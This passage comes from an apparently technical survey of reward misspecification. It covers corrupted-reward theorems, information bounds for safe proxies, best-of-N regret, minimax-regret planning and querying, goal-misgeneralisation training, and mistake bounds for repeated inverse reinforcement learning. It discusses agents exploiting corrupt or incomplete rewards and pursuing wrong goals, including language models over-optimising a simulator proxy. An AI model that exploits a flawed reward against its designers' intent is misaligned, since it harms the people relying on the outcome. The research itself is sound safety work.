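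For example, suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between the kitchen and the shower. In one environment only the kitchen has value, and in the other only the shower does. If the robot spends k steps in the kitchen, its regret is 100 − k in the first environment and k in the second. Splitting its time evenly minimizes its worst-case regret, which is then 50. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves a related result for proportional regret. Over a rich enough reward set, every policy loses at least half the attainable range in the worst case.

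Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, since a reward that may be corrupt in any way carries no information. They then add assumptions that make the problem much easier. Some states are known to be safe, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can travel from any state to any other and stay in any state, which rules out irreversible loss. High true rewards are also common. For instance, at least half of the risky states may have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

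Even so, two natural agents can do almost as badly as possible. One maximises observed reward, and the other is Bayesian and treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. For some classes of environments with n risky states, both have a worst-case average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 with ten risky states. After exploring, the Bayesian agent settles on a favourite state. In another environment that produces the same observations, this favourite has the lowest true reward, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. This requires only two corrupt states. The Bayesian agent can still do well in expectation under its own prior, which may give that environment a very low probability.

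Better feedback can restore a guarantee on regret. Normally an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a corrupt state is the only source of information about its own reward. Everitt and colleagues let agents learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. If the agent can learn about each state from a safe state, or from more than 2q states, it can work out the true reward and its average regret falls to zero. With one corrupt state, three sources are enough for a majority vote. Their upper bound on the expected learning time is finite but grows exponentially with the size of the environment. With 100 states, four actions and trips of up to ten steps, it is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps, although better exploration than the random walk in their proof could be far quicker.

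Majority voting works when the corruption depends on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor. It doesn't help if the designer forgot the press, because the reward is then wrong in the same way from every point of view.

The other remedy is to optimise less precisely. A quantilising agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, then stays there. Suppose there are 1,000 states, all of them risky, and one is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues' formula sets the threshold at 1 − √(1/1000), or about 0.968. At least 32 states pass, so the chance of choosing the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The agents that always chose the state they rated highest could have a regret near 1 under the same conditions. The improvement depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. The agent also has to choose randomly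 among states rather than actions, because random actions will often take it to a corrupt state that many actions lead to.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Everitt and colleagues limit how many states have the wrong reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. Their rewards depend only on outcomes, such as a complete record of future observations, not on the actions that produced them. The designer fixes the proxy before anyone learns about the environment. The agent then learns the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

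They define catastrophe using two baselines:

- An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot is an example, and the robot would probably just fall over. V₀ is the highest expected true reward of any such policy.
- An uninformed reward also contains no information about either, but a capable agent optimises it with full knowledge of the environment. An agent that rearranged the world to satisfy a randomly initialised reward network would probably destroy much of what people value. Marklund and colleagues assume that the expected true reward is close to zero even for the best uninformed reward.

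A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold v between these baselines. The uninformed policy, whose expected true reward is V₀, is always available, so a catastrophe implies an expected regret of at least V₀ − v.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to reach v:

information ≥ (1/p) × [ v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ]

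Here u is the expected true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. The probability p is how reliably, averaged over environments, a capable agent could bring about the single outcome that is easiest to achieve. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and a designer who sends a fixed-length message needs at least that many. If v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes.

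The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve. Naming one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't achieve it, because the agent will move on to the next outcome in the proxy's ranking. In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is achievable with probability p, so the agent tries about 1/p outcomes before it finds one it can achieve. Most of the first 1/p or so outcomes in the ranking therefore have to be safe, and each one requires more information from the designer.

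Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket in the theorem is closer to the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome than to the length of its description. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes only 20 bits, however long its description is. Terabytes are necessary only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They could be that rare among raw records of observations, since nearly all such records are noise, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

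The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is also easy to dispute, because it implies that learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into cells. The reward is constant within each cell but independent between cells, and p becomes the probability of reaching a chosen cell. They argue that similar outcomes are usually attainable in the same environments, so p may hardly change. This is plausible for narrow cells, but a capable agent could nearly always reach a cell as broad as "the grid keeps running as it does now". Then p would be close to 1 and the multiplier would almost disappear.

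The theorem also assumes that what an agent can achieve is unrelated to what the designer wants. People have built much of their environment to suit themselves, so what is easy to achieve may already reflect their preferences. Another strong assumption is that the proxy is fixed in advance, and Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating it through feedback as a possible way around this. They leave open whether the result applies to trained systems with frozen parameters, which may not be optimising any reward when people use them.

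The proxy is dangerous in this model because the agent is capable. An agent that can't find extreme outcomes can't cause them, and a weaker optimiser can even benefit from a poor proxy. To prove this, Marklund and colleagues start with a random choice among the best uninformed policies and use a KL penalty to limit how far the agent moves away from it. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others under the true reward. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right level, and with too much optimisation the agent does worse than V₀.

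### Regret as optimisation increases

Best-of-N sampling makes the amount of optimisation easy to control. A language model writes N responses, a proxy reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. No response can appear more than N times as often as it would from the original model, so the average error of the returned responses is at most N times the original average. If the model writes a harmful response once in a million attempts and the proxy gives it the top score, the system is unlikely to return it at N = 100 but almost certain to return it at N = 10 million.

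Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret of this method for rewards between 0 and a maximum m, assuming that some response gets the maximum proxy score:

Regret ≤ e(√A + √B) + 2m √(½ log(1 + (A − 1)/N))

Here e is the proxy's largest error on any response. One in A of the model's responses has the top proxy score, and one in B is truly the best. The second term disappears as N grows but the first remains, so more samples cannot make up for a bad proxy. Since A and B are at least 1, the bound's limit is never below 2e. For very large N, it therefore does not improve on the elementary argument, which already gives a bound of 2e on regret for a single choice of the response with the highest proxy score.

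Their result is more useful for soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random, favouring those with higher scores. A parameter β controls how strongly it favours them, and an infinite β gives ordinary best-of-N. The soft bound replaces e with the square root of a weighted average of squared errors and adds log(B)/β. Suppose m = 1 and one response in ten is truly the best. The proxy gives all of these responses the top score, but it gives the same score to a worthless response that the model writes once in a million times. For unlimited N, the ordinary bound is 6.3, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1, while the soft bound at β = 10 is about 0.53. This doesn't prove that the soft method has lower regret, since both bounds may be far above the actual regret.

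Aminian and colleagues also ran an experiment with a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, and two reward models of different quality. Another language model judged the answers and served as the true reward. With the weaker reward model, performance fell when N was large, and soft selection made the drop smaller. The judge is also a proxy for what people want, so the experiment measures disagreement between two imperfect scores.

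Flynn can measure regret exactly in the genetic-circuit experiments, because the main design space has only 21,362 designs and the simulators can score all of them. The designs use five libraries of measured gates from three organisms. For each of 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference measure, Flynn took the design that the simplest simulator scored highest and calculated its regret on the same scale from 0 to 1 as before. The mean regret was 0.369. It was at least 0.5 in 25 combinations and zero in only six. Picking valid designs at random would give an expected regret of 0.541, so the simulator helped on average. It helped least with growth burden, which it does not model. For that measure, the design it scored highest was typically better than only 55% of designs.

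Flynn then tested whether search algorithms would find the bad designs. In 16 set-ups with 30 runs each, two algorithms returned designs whose regret was 0.8 to 3.3 times that of the simulator's top design. When language models received the simulator's score and revised their designs, mean regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. Sampling more designs and keeping the best produced no such rise. More capable models did slightly worse on the true measure. Claude Opus 4.5 found the simulator's exact optimum in 86% of runs, against 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and its mean regret was 0.053 higher.

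The sizes of these regrets are less certain than their existence because the main count doesn't account for the order of the gates. When Flynn included order in eight test cases, regret remained positive in all of them but changed by 0.273 on average. In the worst case, it fell from 0.999 to 0.123.

Flynn used about a third of the budget to re-score the simulator's top designs with the reference model, which cut mean excess regret from 0.305 to 0.016. Using the reference model alone gave 0.034, because Flynn could then check fewer designs. Flynn chose the one-third share using the same data, so it may do less well elsewhere. Flynn also tried more cautious scoring rules, which penalise designs when different versions of the simulator disagree or predict poor results. Of the 608 resulting choices, 61 were better than the original, 137 were worse and 410 were unchanged. The disagreement between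 versions was almost unrelated to how far a design fell short on the reference measure, so it gave little warning of the simulator's real errors.

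## Choosing a policy by its worst regret over possible rewards

The bounds so far start from a single proxy and an assumption about its errors. Sometimes a designer can instead give a set of rewards that might be true, for example by saying that the penalty for a broken press is between 0 and 2 per step. The agent can then look for a policy that has low regret under every reward in the set.

### The definition

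Regan and Boutilier define this criterion, minimax regret, in three stages. Let f be the occupancies of the agent's policy, g those of a rival policy, and r a reward in the reward set.

Regret(f, r) = max over g of (r · g − r · f)

Max regret(f) = max over r in the reward set of Regret(f, r)

Minimax regret = min over f of Max regret(f)

The first line is ordinary regret under one candidate reward. The second is the policy's largest regret under any candidate, and the third minimizes this largest regret over policies. If the minimax regret is δ and the set contains the true reward, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under the true reward.

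For the robot at the dock, the short route is worth 9 − 4.5c if a broken press reduces the reward by c per step, and the long route is always worth 8.1. If c can be anything from 0 to 2, the short route has a regret of up to 8.1 and the long route up to 0.9. A robot that takes the short route one time in ten and the long route otherwise does slightly better. Its expected regret is 0.81 at both c = 0 and c = 2, and no policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

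The idea comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957) presents it as Savage's 1951 improvement on an older rule, maximin. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) calculates the loss of each act in every possible state of the world, and Regan and Boutilier replace the states with candidate rewards. Savage preferred the word "loss" because "regret" seemed "charged with emotion", and he defended the rule only for cases where the worst loss is small. In his 1971 preface to the book's second edition, he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

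### Regan and Boutilier's algorithm

Minimax regret can be written as a linear program that finds the policy f and the smallest number δ such that r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every candidate reward r and every rival policy g. This gives infinitely many constraints, but the program needs only one for each corner of the reward set, with that corner's optimal policy as g. A set with separate upper and lower limits on 50 rewards still has 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵, so Regan and Boutilier add constraints only as they are needed.

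1. A master linear program finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against a short list of rewards and rival policies.
2. A subproblem takes this policy and searches the whole reward set for the reward that does it the most damage.
3. If the damage exceeds the master program's δ, the new reward and its optimal policy join the list and the master program runs again. If the two numbers agree, the policy is optimal.

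Suppose the list is empty and the robot begins with the short route. The subproblem finds a penalty of 2, under which the long route is better by 8.1. With that pair on the list, the master program switches to the long route and sets δ to 0. The subproblem then finds a penalty of 0, under which the short route is better by 0.9. With both pairs on the list, the master program mixes the routes and sets δ to 0.81. The subproblem finds no reward that gives this mixture a larger regret, so the algorithm stops.

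The master program's δ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because the program considers only some of the possible rewards. The subproblem gives an upper bound, because it finds the worst-case regret of one particular policy. A designer who runs out of time therefore has a usable policy and knows that its worst-case regret exceeds the optimum by at most the difference between the two bounds.

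The subproblem is the hardest part to compute because the reward and the rival policy are both unknown and the formula multiplies them together. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, which they can solve exactly only for small MDPs. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) also treats the problem as intractable in general. Letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values is much faster, and in tests on random MDPs the resulting minimax regrets were off by well under 10% on average. However, this gives only a lower bound, so the policy's true worst-case regret may be higher.

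### Maximin and expected value

Maximin chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. It can disagree with minimax regret even when there are only two policies and two candidate rewards. The table gives each policy's value under both rewards, and its worst regret with and without a third policy, c.

| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Worst regret without c | Worst regret with c |
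|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| c | −1 | 12 | – | 11 |

Without c, maximin picks a, because a's lowest value is 2 and b's is 1. Minimax regret picks b, because b's largest regret is 1 and a's is 8.

Maximin also depends on where each reward has its zero. Luce and Raiffa describe a $10 bonus that a person receives in one state of the world whatever they do, and argue that it should not affect the choice. Suppose every policy gets 5 extra under reward 2. The lowest value for a is still 2, but the lowest for b rises to 6, so maximin switches to b. The regrets don't change, so minimax regret doesn't need the candidate rewards to have a common zero, though it does need them to have a common unit.

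When the reward set is defined by separate lower and upper limits on the reward for each state and action, maximin is the same as planning with the lowest allowed reward everywhere. The upper limits have no effect, so maximin cannot account for how much reward the agent is giving up.

Savage's ladder example shows how evidence can be worthless under maximin. A person has a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away loses 1, while using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 through injuries if it isn't. Suppose a free test is right 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test has an expected loss of 1.45. Throwing the ladder away loses only 1, so a person using maximin does that whatever the test result. But throwing it away untested has a maximum regret of 2, compared with 0.45 for following the test, so the test is worth using if the aim is to minimize maximum regret.

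Maximin is still the better criterion when the absolute level of a policy's value matters. If the factory closes whenever that value falls below 2, the designer should choose policy a. Luce and Raiffa quote a related doubt from the statistician Herman Chernoff, who saw no proof that falling from 11 to 9 causes as much regret as falling from 5 to 3.

Choosing by expected value makes the result depend on the prior, as it did at the dock. Here b has a higher expected value than a whenever the probability of reward 2 is below 8/9. Minimax regret gives b without requiring a prior, but it does so even for a designer who is 95% sure of reward 2 and would do better in expectation with a.

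### When an unused option changes the choice

Adding policy c raises the highest attainable value under reward 2 from 2 to 12, so a and b each have 10 more regret there. Among policies that don't randomise, minimax regret now picks a instead of b, so adding c changes the choice even though the agent doesn't use c.

This looks irrational. Savage imagines telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". Luce and Raiffa describe a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis, learns that "undecided" is also an allowed answer, and then changes the diagnosis to no tuberculosis. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied which axioms decision criteria satisfy. Luce and Raiffa draw on Milnor and Chernoff for an axiom that excludes such behaviour by requiring that adding options never turns a rejected option into a chosen one. Minimax regret violates this axiom,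 but maximin and expected value satisfy it.

Randomising removes the problem in this example. Tossing a fair coin between b and c gives expected values of 4.5 and 6.5, which beat a under both rewards. It also lowers worst-case regret to 5.5. For the same reason, no prior would make a the best of the three. An MDP allows random policies, so an agent would have no reason to choose a.

But Savage showed that the effect can survive randomisation. The following set of policies is one such case.

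| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Worst regret without P5 | Worst regret with P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| P2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| P3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| P4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| P5 | −20 | 14 | – | 30 |

Adding P5 changes the best choice from P2 to P3. No mixture has a lower worst-case regret than the best choice, with or without P5. P5 gets no weight, but its high value under reward 2 increases the regret from doing badly under that reward.

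One reply is that a new option can carry information. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon because the steak may be bad. The waiter then mentions snails and frogs' legs, which the diner hates, and the diner switches to steak because only good restaurants serve such things. They conclude that the axiom applies only if new options don't change what the person believes about the world. This reply doesn't justify choosing P3, since adding P5 gives the agent no information about which reward is true.

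Savage accepted that minimax regret does not find the best option and defended it as a rule of thumb for people who cannot say which option is best. He argued that someone who could rank all options consistently would in effect already have a prior. Luce and Raiffa report a theorem to this effect. If a criterion satisfies a strong version of the axiom and six others, there is a prior under which every option it chooses has the highest expected value. The other six axioms are open to dispute, and one of them alone rules out maximin. Still, the theorem shows that a designer who gives up minimax regret for this reason may have to supply the probabilities that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

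Savage also interpreted the rule as a compromise within a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might switch to duck after learning that goose is available, because members who prefer goose would now have more to complain about if chicken were served. If each candidate reward represents a person with a claim on the outcome, the change from P2 to P3 seems less strange.

If new options change how a person ranks the old ones, Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, takes this as a sign that the person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that no single probability distribution captures.

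Comparing policies two at a time stops a third from affecting the comparison, but Luce and Raiffa show that the resulting preferences can form a cycle. In their example, the first option beats the second with a worst-case regret of 5 against 10, the second beats the third with 6 against 8, and the third beats the first with 5 against 9.

The objection matters less to a designer who only wants a limit on losses. That limit is defined relative to the best available policy, so it ought to change when a better policy becomes available. The objection matters more if the agent recalculates its choice as it acts, because its own actions then change which policies are available.

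### Plans abandoned midway

Suppose the robot's first step leads either to a room where it must follow c or to a room where it can choose between a and b. If it doesn't randomise, the plan with the lowest worst-case regret at the start is a, at 10. It enters the second room, where c is no longer available. If it now recalculates using only the remaining policies, b has a worst-case regret of 1 and a has 8, so it switches to b. Measured from the start, b has a worst-case regret of 11, so minimising regret a second time leaves the robot with a weaker guarantee than if it had kept to its plan.

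This is dynamic inconsistency. If the robot keeps c in the comparison after losing it, the worst regret is still 10 for a and 11 for b, so the robot sticks to the plan. Halpern and Leung show that counting lost options prevents this inconsistency when no new information arrives.

A different solution is to plan around the inconsistency. A "sophisticated" agent predicts its later choices by working backwards and rules out plans that it would not carry out. The robot would see that it will choose b in the second room, so it would rule out a, leaving b and c, each with a worst-case regret of 11. It would then carry out the plan it chose, but it couldn't achieve the worst-case regret of 10 that a binding commitment to a would have guaranteed. It is also unclear which plans such an agent should count when it calculates regret. The economist Takashi Hayashi counts only the plans the agent would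 carry out, while *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) argues that other choices can be justified too.

New information makes it harder for the agent to be consistent, even if it counts lost options. Suppose the robot has two plans and is equally likely to end up in the east or west wing. The table shows the regrets of each plan.

| | East, reward 1 | East, reward 2 | West, reward 1 | West, reward 2 |
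|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At the start, plan A has an expected regret of 1 whichever reward is true, and plan B has 1.5. But once the robot is in the east wing, plan A's regret could be 2, so plan B looks safer. The same happens in the west wing, so the robot switches to plan B in either case and raises its expected regret from 1 to 1.5.

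The example also shows why dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP, does not work for minimax regret. Dynamic programming starts from the last decisions and works backwards, solving each situation separately. Here it would assume reward 1 in the east wing and reward 2 in the west, although only one of them can be true. Regan and Boutilier say this gives an imaginary opponent too much power. Their algorithm instead chooses one reward for the entire policy.

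Certain conditions restore consistency for agents that have a set of probability distributions instead of a single prior. The best known is rectangularity. Roughly, if one distribution's probabilities for what the agent will learn are combined with another's probabilities for what follows, the result must also be in the set. Halpern and Leung report that Hayashi proved rectangularity sufficient for consistency under minimax expected regret, given certain assumptions, but they note that real problems often fail the condition. Hayashi also showed that, if lost options don't count toward regret, consistency requires the agent to have a single probability distribution at every stage after the first.

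A designer can calculate the policy once from the starting state and have the agent follow it until someone supplies new information about the reward. When the agent recalculates, it should keep the original comparator. If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, and the information only rules out candidate rewards, recalculating this way can't increase the agent's worst-case regret, because it can always continue with the old plan. If chance is involved, as in the two wings, worst-case regret may increase.

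### Asking only the questions that affect regret

A designer can shrink the set of possible rewards by answering questions about them. Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret to choose the questions. Each question is whether the reward for a particular state and action is at least some number, and the answer cuts the range of that reward in half.

In the press example, the robot could ask whether the penalty is at least 1. If the answer is yes, the long route is optimal for every remaining penalty, so the minimax regret is zero even though half of the original range is still possible. If the answer is no, the minimax regret falls only from 0.81 to 0.72, and the robot should ask again.

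Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest remaining range. The second, called "current solution", uses the agent's policy and the rival policy that causes the most regret. It multiplies each reward's range by the discounted time that either policy spends collecting that reward, and picks the reward with the largest product. Narrowing the range of a reward that neither policy collects can't reduce the minimax regret, so the second method never picks it.

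They tested both methods on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution method, minimax regret reached zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The combined width of the ranges was then still 67.8% of its starting value. Asking about the widest range reduced the combined width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. The current-solution method used no questions on most state-action pairs and up to eight on a few important ones. It found a nearly optimal policy in under 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good.

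The second test was a computing task in which a controller moves three units of resources between two servers as demand changes. To answer a question, a server has to run extensive simulations to work out what an allocation is worth. The task has 90 states and ten actions, or 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 106.5 different pairs on average, or 12%. When Regan and Boutilier used maximin policies to choose the questions, the questions covered over 68% of the pairs and reduced regret more slowly. The servers' values could only rise with more resources or demand, so one answer often narrowed several ranges.

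These results support the idea that an agent can act optimally while most of the reward is still uncertain, but the experiments are small and every answer was correct. If a person wrongly says that the penalty is below 1, the set no longer contains the true reward, and a minimax regret of zero guarantees nothing about regret against that reward. People may also confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, a problem Regan and Boutilier leave open. They suggest asking people to compare whole trajectories instead. An agent can also learn from a demonstration after it makes a mistake.

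### Asking about side effects

The best mixture in the press example breaks the press one time in twenty. A designer might reasonably refuse to let the robot take that risk before anyone has told it what the press is worth.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a robot that treats unknown side effects as forbidden. In their example, a person tells a robot to turn off a switch, but boxes, doors and a carpet are in the way. The robot knows the reward for the task but not which boxes it may move, which doors it may open or whether it may dirty the carpet. It starts with the best policy that has no side effects and may ask one question about which side effects are allowed.

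A good question could save the robot a lot of effort. Permission to cross the carpet helps if it opens a much shorter route, but not if a locked door blocks the way beyond it. Zhang and colleagues choose the question that minimises worst-case regret over the person's possible answers, and they prove that their method finds it. In a shorter version of the work, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), they report that the method is much faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best known heuristic.

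The uncertainty therefore slows the robot but never puts the carpet at risk. The delay may be needless, since the robot avoids even harmless changes until it has permission. The method also needs a list of the features that might matter, and a forgotten press could be missing from that list too. Finally, the robot must already know one safe policy. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same group, drops this last requirement. If every route to the switch has some side effect, the robot asks as few questions as it can, on average, until it either finds a safe policy or proves that there isn't one.

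### Minimax regret in training

Minimax regret can take its worst case over environments instead of rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses it against goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward learns to pursue a different goal that happened to work during training. In one example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner scores nearly as well as one that looks for cheese.

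Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed distribution of mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can fail to remove the wrong goal. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy within ε of the best average. If the two goals require different behaviour in at most a fraction ε of training mazes, the policy may still pursue the wrong goal in all of them. For example, let ε be 0.01, so the goals differ in at most 1% of training mazes. If they differ in 90% of mazes after training, and pursuing the wrong goal loses more than 0.5 in each, the policy can lose more than 0.45 on average.

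Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that selects the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese away from where the mouse goes. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them and the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore at most ε on average over any later distribution of the same mazes. If the mouse sees only part of the maze, the bound also has to include the regret that no policy could avoid.

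Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, varying how often training mazes separated the two goals. With ordinary training, agents in two of the worlds pursued the wrong goal until such mazes made up about 10% of training. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all the regret-based methods prevented it at 1%. The most advanced method makes small edits to mazes that produced high regret. When it could calculate the best possible score exactly, it prevented the problem in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

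The theorem assumes that the adversary can find the worst maze, but real adversaries sometimes can't. When the revealing mazes were absent from training, the methods failed unless the edits could create them. Regret also has to be estimated when nobody knows the best possible score, usually by subtracting the agent's current average score in a maze from the highest score it has ever achieved there. In the world where a mouse collects keys to open chests, one of the two that needed about 10%, this estimate made the editing method worse than ordinary training. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the revealing mazes, so the estimate of the best score was too low and understated the agent's regret there.

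The method also relies on the specified reward being right in the unusual mazes. If a designer trained the factory robot this way but left the press out of the reward, the adversary would search for floor plans where the robot reaches the bench too slowly, and breaking the press would never add to the measured regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future work treat the true goal as uncertain in rare situations. Minimax regret would then have to cover the worst case over rewards as well as environments, making the search even harder.

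## Bounds when the designer corrects the agent repeatedly

Most designers don't have to settle the reward in advance, because they can watch the agent and correct it. Turner and colleagues model this exchange as the specification game and aim for low regret over the whole game, but they do not prove a bound on that regret. Their two formal results concern a penalty on changes in attainable value and show only that the penalised reward and its Q-function converge as the agent learns.

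Proving a bound requires details that their description of the game leaves open, such as how the designer notices a bad policy, what a correction contains and whether corrections can be wrong. Researchers have proved bounds for several games that specify these details. These bounds all count regret from the start of each round, so they leave out damage that carries over from earlier rounds.

### A hidden reward behind every task

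Amin and colleagues study repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward function from behaviour over a series of tasks. A person has a hidden reward θ, with one number for each state, that stays the same in every task. Each task adds a known reward R, so the true reward for the task is θ + R. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers the principles of good driving that are hard to write down, such as not boxing in other cars.

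Each round has three steps:

1. A task arrives, and the agent sees its starting states, transitions and task reward. Tasks can come in any order, and an adversary who has watched the agent may choose them.
2. The agent proposes a policy.
3. If the policy's regret is at most a tolerance e, the person does nothing. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the person shows it the occupancies of an optimal policy.

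At the start, the agent knows only that every entry of θ lies between −1 and 1. It may never learn θ exactly. For example, if the same task arrives every day, infinitely many hidden rewards fit the person's behaviour, but the agent can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes. Amin and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the number of mistakes, which doesn't require the agent to identify θ.

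A mistake bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an example from a related problem, in which a learner has to produce valid sentences of an unknown language. Two candidate languages share a large but finite number of sentences. The learner can safely use the shared sentences until they run out, and then has to guess. It makes only one mistake, but an adversary can delay that mistake for as long as the shared sentences last. Similarly, a factory robot could work for a year without a mistake before it meets the first task in which the press matters.

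### Why the number of mistakes is limited

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards that contains the hidden reward, θ, and plans as if the ellipsoid's centre, θ̂, were θ. After a mistake, it discards half of the ellipsoid, and the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the other half becomes the new set of candidates.

To see which half to discard, let f be the occupancies of the agent's policy and g those of the demonstrated one, both scaled to sum to 1. The agent made a mistake, so

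(θ + R) · (g − f) > e

The agent's policy was the best one for the centre, so

(θ̂ + R) · (g − f) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the task reward:

(θ − θ̂) · (g − f) > e

The hidden reward therefore lies on a known side of a cut through the old ellipsoid's centre. By a standard result, the new ellipsoid has at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))) times the volume of the old one, where d is the number of unknown entries in θ. With d = 10, each mistake reduces the volume by at least 4.4%.

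The volume can't shrink forever, because candidates close to θ always survive. For a discarded candidate θ′, the product (θ′ − θ̂) · (g − f) is negative, so (θ − θ′) · (g − f) is greater than e. The absolute values of the entries of g − f add up to at most 2, so θ′ must differ from θ by more than e/2 in at least one entry. Even if θ is at a corner of the starting cube, the surviving candidates leave room for a ball of radius e/4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d around the cube. The two volumes have a ratio of (4√d/e)ᵈ, whose natural logarithm is d log(4√d/e). Each mistake uses up at least 1/(2(d + 1)) of that logarithm, so the number of mistakes M satisfies

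M ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/e)

For d = 10 and e = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065. Here d is one less than the number of states, because adding a constant to every state's reward changes nothing, so the agent can fix one state's reward at zero. If θ instead gives weights to d features of the states, the expression inside the logarithm is multiplied by another factor of d, and the bound for ten features rises to about 1,571.

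The algorithm can learn slowly even from clear corrections. In the press example, suppose that only the penalty for a broken press is unknown, that it lies between 0 and 2, and that its true value is 0.1. The short route is then worth 8.55 and the long route 8.1, so taking the long route has a regret of 0.45, which is a mistake if the designer tolerates only 0.4. The robot first plans with a penalty of 1, takes the long route and receives a demonstration of the short one. It discards every value above 1 and plans with 0.5, then with 0.25, and takes the long route both times. After this third mistake, it plans with 0.125 and takes the short route. The first demonstration had already shown that the penalty was at most 0.2, but the algorithm always cuts the remaining range at its centre, so it discarded only the values above 1.

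Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/e) mistakes. In their construction, each entry of θ is random, and each task asks the agent whether one entry is above or below a threshold. The adversary puts the threshold in the middle of that entry's remaining range, so the agent is wrong about half the time. One pass through all d entries produces about d/2 mistakes and halves every range. After about log₂(1/e) passes, the remaining errors are too small to count. For d = 10 and e = 0.1, this gives roughly 17 mistakes.

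Much of the gap between 17 and 1,065 comes from using ellipsoids. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the centre of gravity of the remaining region. Grünbaum proved that any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at least 37% of the volume on each side. With this result, Amin and colleagues' argument gives a bound of about 2.2 d log(4/e), which has the same order as the lower bound and comes to 80 mistakes in the same case. The exact centre of gravity is hard to compute in many dimensions, but random sampling can approximate it.

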